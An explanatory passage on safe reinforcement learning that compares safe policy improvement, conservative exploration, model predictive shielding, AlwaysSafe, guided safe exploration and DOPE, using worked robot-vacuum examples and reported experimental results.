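| Straight on | 100 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Right | 3 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Suppose a baseline policy chooses among three actions and goes right with probability 0.2. Going right has the highest estimated value, but it has rarely been tried. A method that trusted all the estimates would always go right. SPIBB, a method from Laroche and colleagues, keeps the probability of going right at 0.2 and moves the remaining 0.8 to the better of the two well-tested actions. In their tests on a grid world and on randomly generated Markov decision processes, SPIBB did better than existing algorithms both on average and in avoiding bad results. The soft version from 2019 also allows small changes to the probabilities of rarely tried actions.

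Sometimes nobody can write the baseline policy down, for example when doctors or farmers made the decisions. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate it from the records and prove that a guarantee relative to the true baseline still holds. In their experiments, policies trained with the estimated baseline performed almost as well as those trained with the true one.

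"Safe" has a different meaning here because the guarantee concerns reward. The new policy may fall down the stairs more often than the old one if it also collects enough extra dust. To prevent this, the designer has to include falls in the reward. The method also can't improve on a baseline that never varies. If the old robot always went left, the data has no records of other actions, so SPIBB will always go left too.

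### A floor on reward during exploration

*Conservative exploration* sets a similar floor but lets the agent collect new data. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) requires that the agent's total performance never fall significantly below what the baseline would have achieved by that point in learning. Following the baseline gives the agent room to try other policies that might do worse.

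Suppose the baseline collects 10 units of dust a day, and the robot's total must never fall below 90% of what the baseline would have collected. After nine days of baseline cleaning, the robot has 90 units. The minimum for day ten is also 90, so the robot can experiment that day even if it might collect nothing. If it does collect nothing, it needs another nine days of baseline cleaning before it can experiment again. If it collects 12 units, its total is 102 and the minimum for day eleven is 99, so it can experiment again the next day.

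A stricter rule would require the agent to do at least as well as the baseline at every moment. The 2020 paper explains why this is impossible when the environment doesn't reset. An experiment can leave the robot in the cellar with a nearly empty battery, and returning to the baseline route doesn't help if that route starts in the hallway. The agent therefore has to be especially careful about where an experiment may leave it.

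A floor on total reward also allows very poor performance after a long run of good performance. For environments that do reset, *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) instead requires the expected reward in every episode to be not much worse than the baseline's.

According to *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023), conservative exploration restricts the learning process, whereas a constrained MDP restricts which final policy counts as best. The best policy always earns at least as much reward as the baseline, so a floor based on the baseline's reward never excludes it. A constrained MDP's cost limit can exclude it, because the cost may be unrelated to the reward. Conservative exploration therefore suits a company that wants to try a new recommendation system without losing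 much revenue. It doesn't protect a robot vacuum rewarded for collecting dust from falling down the stairs, unless a fall would reduce the dust it collects enough to violate the floor.

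## Can a shield and a safe baseline policy be used together?

A shield and a safe baseline policy can be used together. The most developed combination is *model predictive shielding*, in which the agent may take an action only if a known backup policy could still bring it to safety afterwards. Other methods compute a safe baseline from a model of the safety-relevant dynamics, or train one in a simulator and have it intervene when a new learner is in danger.

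A backup policy only has to get the agent out of danger from the states where it takes over, but it must do so without a single violation. The baselines in the last two sections instead have to keep the expected cost of a whole episode within the limit.

### Checking one escape route

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, assumes known, deterministic dynamics, so each action has exactly one result. The method needs a set of *invariant states*, in which the backup policy can keep the agent safe forever. These are usually states of rest, such as a quadcopter hovering in place. A state is *recoverable* if the backup policy leads from it to an invariant state within N steps and meets no unsafe state on the way. Before each action, the shield does the following:

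1. Predict the state x′ that the agent's action leads to.
2. Simulate the backup policy from x′ for up to N steps.
3. If x′ is recoverable, execute the agent's action. Otherwise, execute the backup policy's action.

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner is driving down a corridor towards the stairs. In each step, it can raise its speed by 1, keep it or lower it by 1, and it then moves that number of cells. The backup policy lowers the speed by 1 in every step. The robot is at speed 2 with five free cells ahead:

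| Agent's choice | Cells covered in this step | Cells covered while braking | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up to 3 | 3 | 2 + 1 | 6 | blocked |
| Stay at 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | allowed |
| Slow down to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | allowed |

This takes a few simulated steps from a single state, whereas the fixpoint algorithm would have to classify every combination of position and speed, and start again whenever the furniture moved. A designer could instead include the furniture in the state, but the number of states would grow enormously. Bastani developed the method mainly for robots that have to cope with new surroundings.

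The combination is safe because the robot starts in a recoverable state and every step keeps it in one. If the shield accepts the agent's action, it has already checked that the next state is recoverable. If the shield rejects the action, the backup policy takes the next step of an escape already known to work, so the next state is also recoverable.

The backup policy doesn't have to work everywhere, since the simulation shows where it fails. Bastani trains part of it by reinforcement learning. A poor backup policy makes the shield more restrictive but not less safe, whereas a baseline method breaks the cost limit if its baseline does. But as with any shield, the model has to be accurate.

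### Why a full shield allows more

Suppose a side passage branches off three cells ahead, and the robot can turn into it at full speed. Speeding up to 3 is now safe. The fixpoint algorithm would find this because it checks every possible response, but model predictive shielding still blocks the action because its backup policy only brakes in a straight line.

Every recoverable state is in the winning region, since the backup policy is a way to stay safe. But the winning region may also contain states where the backup policy fails and another manoeuvre would keep the agent safe. In the corridor without a side passage, braking keeps the agent safe whenever any manoeuvre can, so the two shields allow the same actions if N is large enough.

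Bastani tested the effect of the backup policy on a cart that had to move right while keeping a pole within about 9 degrees of upright. The cart barely moved when the backup policy could only hold the pole steady near rest. It got further when the backup policy could also bring a moving cart back to rest, though not as far as without a shield. Bastani then ran the controllers for 1,000 steps after training them on 200-step runs. The unshielded policy was in unsafe states almost the whole time, while the shielded one stayed safe throughout. Both experiments tested finished policies, not agents that were still learning.

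### Simplex and predictive safety filters

Control engineers have used the same structure since the 1990s under the name *Simplex architecture*. An unverified, complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple, verified one takes over before the system leaves the region from which it can recover. Engineers typically compute this region in advance, whereas model predictive shielding tests one state at a time while the robot runs.

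A *predictive safety filter* also looks ahead at run time, but it searches for a rescue plan instead of simulating a fixed policy. Bastani describes an early version, model predictive safety certification. If an optimiser finds a safe plan from the next state, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the system follows the safe plan from its current state. In the corridor, this search could find the side passage. The filter must solve an optimisation problem at every step, and according to Bastani, work up to 2019 focused on linear systems, where such problems are manageable.

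### When the backup policy blocks progress

A backup policy that doesn't take the task into account can trap the agent in a loop. For example, a robot heads for an obstacle, the backup policy stops it, and the same thing happens each time it sets off again. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed response with a planner. When the safety check fails, the planner looks five steps ahead, considers only recoverable states, and picks the path with the most reward, using the agent's own estimates for what happens after those steps. If it finds no path, the ordinary backup policy takes over, so safety doesn't depend on the planner's success.

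Banerjee and colleagues compared the two versions on 13 simulated tasks with five runs each. In the eight tasks with moving obstacles, the planner version intervened 76% less often. In one of the hardest tasks, the agent had to get through openings in two rotating walls. With the ordinary version, which intervened about 240 times per episode, the agent earned a reward of −0.9. With the planner version, which intervened 24 times, it earned 13.0. The ordinary backup policy kept pushing the agent back out of the first opening, so the agent rarely saw what lay beyond it.

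The planner didn't help in a task where a car had to climb a hill. The ordinary version earned slightly more reward there, 85.1 against 81.2. Planning also took 0.4 seconds per step on average, which is slow for a moving robot. Banerjee and colleagues expect faster code to reduce this time. Both versions need a perfect deterministic model.

### Learning the dynamics around a backup policy

*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to environments with random dynamics. Goodall (2026) objects in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* that this extension relies on heuristics that break the guarantee. Another version simulates many random futures, but this takes a lot of computation when the permitted risk is small. To confirm with 95% confidence that a risk is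 below 1 in 100,000, the shield would need about 300,000 simulated runs without a failure.

Goodall's method learns the dynamics from the agent's own data with Gaussian processes and calculates the uncertainty directly. For each of the next N steps, it computes a region that should contain the true state with high probability. The shield accepts an action only if all these regions contain no unsafe states and the last one lies inside the invariant set. The permitted risks add up over the episode, so a risk of 0.0001 per step over 1,000 steps gives a total risk of at most 10%.

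The experiments covered ten tasks, with five runs each. The table gives the average reward at the end of training for four of these tasks, with the probability of staying safe in brackets. CPO and PPO-Lag are common algorithms that learn from experience to respect a cost limit.

| Task | Goodall's shield | Ordinary backup shield | Shield with planner | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive around an obstacle (harder version) | 22.9 (100%) | −1.8 (100%) | 20.2 (100%) | 15.3 (94%) | 34.2 (0%) |
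| Move a cart with a pole | 30.7 (100%) | 43.2 (100%) | 65.1 (100%) | 152.0 (98%) | 171.0 (81%) |
| Climb a hill by car | 91.3 (100%) | 85.1 (100%) | 81.2 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88%) |
| Hop on one leg | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) |

The new shield allowed no violations at the end of training in any of the ten tasks, but it did allow some early on, while its model was still inaccurate, so it doesn't yet make exploration safe from the first trial. Its advantage over the planner version is also uncertain. In the obstacle task, the difference was 2.7, smaller than the standard errors of 5.8 and 13.9. However, the two older shields were tested under easier conditions, because they were given the exact dynamics and ran without disturbances or sensor noise.

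In the hopping task, the new shield intervened at every step. The backup controller kept the robot upright and collected the reward for not falling, while the learned policy contributed nothing. The designers also built that controller from the simulator's own dynamics. Even when the agent learns the dynamics itself, building the backup policy may require a good model beforehand.

### AlwaysSafe: a baseline from known safety dynamics

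*AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) enforces a limit on expected cost using the kind of model a shield needs. The model covers only the few state variables that affect safety, and the designer knows their dynamics. Every policy defined on this smaller model must have the same expected cost there as in the full environment. The algorithm can then compute a policy that meets the limit before the first trial, so it doesn't need a baseline policy.

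This *abstract policy* is safe but may earn little reward, because it ignores everything outside the small model. Suppose a trip past the stairs has an expected cost of 0.1 and the limit τ is 0.05, so the robot can make the trip in at most half of all episodes. Suppose also that there is dust by the stairs in half of all episodes. The small model doesn't include dust, so the abstract policy chooses at random when to go and finds dust in only 25% of episodes. A *ground policy*, which uses the full state, can go exactly when it detects dust, so it finds dust in 50% of episodes at the same expected cost.

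But the ground policy is safe only if the robot knows how often there is dust. If there is dust in 80% of episodes, the expected cost rises to 0.08 and exceeds the limit. Simão and colleagues therefore treat the abstract policy as safe, though it may not be optimal, and the ground policy as one that can become optimal but has no safety guarantee. During training, their algorithm moves from a conservative policy to a greedy one without exceeding the limit. They report that it always stayed safe in their tests, even when safety and reward conflicted, and that it improved performance when the two were aligned.

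Bura and colleagues, who developed DOPE, object that AlwaysSafe tightens the cost limit with a heuristic, has no regret bound, and works only if the safety-relevant variables can be separated from the rest. The missing regret bound is a real gap, but their three-state test, in which AlwaysSafe learned slowly, is weak evidence because it is small and compares AlwaysSafe with their own method.

### Guided safe exploration: a rescuer trained in a simulator

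In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) train a safe policy, the *guide*, in a simulator or laboratory where accidents do no harm. The guide receives a safety signal but no information about the later task. It earns a bonus for covering distance, so it learns to explore instead of standing still. A new policy, the *student*, then learns the actual task in the real environment.

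The student starts each episode. Once it incurs a cost, the guide takes over until the episode ends. The student also receives a bonus for choosing actions that the guide would likely choose, and this bonus shrinks as the student becomes safer.

Yang and colleagues prove that the guide is safe in the real environment if the simulator reproduces the expected costs and its cost limit is no higher than the real one. The proof doesn't cover the mixture of guide and student. Unlike a backup shield, the guide steps in only after something has gone wrong. This may be acceptable when the first mistake is minor, such as bumping into a chair, but it is too late if the robot has already driven off the top of a staircase.

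They tested the method on three simulated navigation tasks, with ten runs each. The guided agent stayed within the cost limit throughout training. The only other method that did so had an expert policy already trained on the real task. Algorithms that started from scratch broke the limit early in training, and starting them from a pre-trained policy didn't make them safe.

Other ways of dividing control between guide and student worked less well:

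| Who acts | Result |
|---|---|
| Student, then guide after the first cost | within the limit, and the student learned the task |
| Guide only | within the limit, but the student didn't learn a safe optimal policy |
| Student only | over the limit early in training |
| Guide less and less often, on a fixed schedule | over the limit in two of the three tasks |

These results don't count the interactions needed to train the guide. Yang and colleagues argue that these become negligible if one guide is used for many tasks, which is reasonable for a robot maker but less so for a single project.

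### A shield for one rule and a baseline for another

A designer can also use a shield and a baseline method side by side. Suppose a robot must never fall down the stairs, and its average battery use must stay below a limit. A worst-case shield can prevent falls while DOPE learns a policy that keeps battery use below the limit. If the agent can see the shield's state, a fixed shield and its environment together form an MDP, so DOPE's guarantee still applies.

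The designer has to measure the baseline's cost with the shield on, because the shield may replace some of the baseline's actions. A shield with memory also adds states to the problem. The water tank's shield tracks six valve histories, which can multiply the number of states by six. The length of DOPE's baseline phase grows with the square of the number of states, so that phase could become 36 times as long.

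### The same problem for both methods

Suppose the robot moves along a row of five cells, with its dock in cell 1 and the stairs in cell 5. Each episode starts at the dock and lasts five steps. In each step, the robot drives forward or reverses by one cell, except that reversing at the dock leaves it there. Cell 4 is as slippery as the landing in the earlier example, so reversing there can also end on the stairs.

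A worst-case shield takes the list of possible transitions as input. In the first backward pass, it marks cell 4 as dangerous because both actions there can end on the stairs. The second pass marks no more cells, since the robot can still reverse from cell 3. The shield allows both actions in cells 1 and 2 but only reversing in cell 3. A backup shield allows the same actions if its backup policy is to always reverse to the dock and it checks every possible outcome.

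DOPE is given no transitions. It gets a baseline policy that never leaves the first two cells, so c0 = 0. If a fall costs 1 and τ = 0.05, the safety margin is 0.05. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula for the baseline phase gives

S²AH⁴ / (τ − c0)² = 5² × 2 × 5⁴ / 0.05² = 12.5 million episodes.

Even with a margin of 1, it would be 31,250 episodes.

| | Worst-case shield | Backup shield | DOPE |
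|---|---|---|---|
| Given | possible transitions, unsafe states | the same, plus a backup policy | baseline policy, its expected cost, the limit |
| Interactions before the agent may try something new | none | none | about 12.5 million episodes |
| Guarantee | no falls, if the model is complete | no falls, if the model is complete | expected cost at most 0.05 in every episode, with high probability |
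| Can the robot ever clean cell 4? | no | no | yes, if the risk fits within the limit |

DOPE has the advantage in the last row. If the wheels slip 1% of the time, one trip to cell 4 and back has an expected cost of 0.01, so DOPE can eventually clean there, with about one fall per 100 trips. A probabilistic shield with η = 0.05 would also allow the trip, but the designer would have to know the slip rate.

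The numbers of interactions differ mostly because the designers start with different knowledge. If DOPE's designer also knew the transition probabilities and costs, a linear program could find the safe policies without any interaction. Someone would have to test the transitions if the shield's designer didn't know them. Ruling out a 1% hazard takes 368 tries per combination of cell and action, or 2,944 for the eight combinations outside the stairs. During this testing, every attempt to drive forward from cell 4 would end in a fall.

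Not every baseline method needs DOPE's 12.5 million episodes. The simple random method from the two-house example could try something new in 5% of episodes from the first day. The shield's figure of zero covers only the interactions needed for safety, and the agent still needs others to find out where the dust is.

### Has anyone tested them against each other?

No study seems to have directly compared a precomputed shield with a method such as DOPE. The closest is the three-state experiment by Bura and colleagues, where AlwaysSafe used known safety dynamics, and DOPE and OptPess-LP used a baseline policy. DOPE learned fastest, although it had no model of the dynamics. But AlwaysSafe limits expected cost and doesn't block individual actions, so the experiment provides little evidence about shields.

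Banerjee and colleagues tested shields, as did Goodall, but both compared them with methods that had no safe baseline policy to start from, such as CPO and PPO-Lag. Yang and colleagues didn't compare their guide with a shield, but they suggest combining the two in future work.

A fair test would give both methods the same prior knowledge, for example by deriving the baseline policy from the shield's model. It would also report both falls and average cost, since each method is designed to control only one of them.
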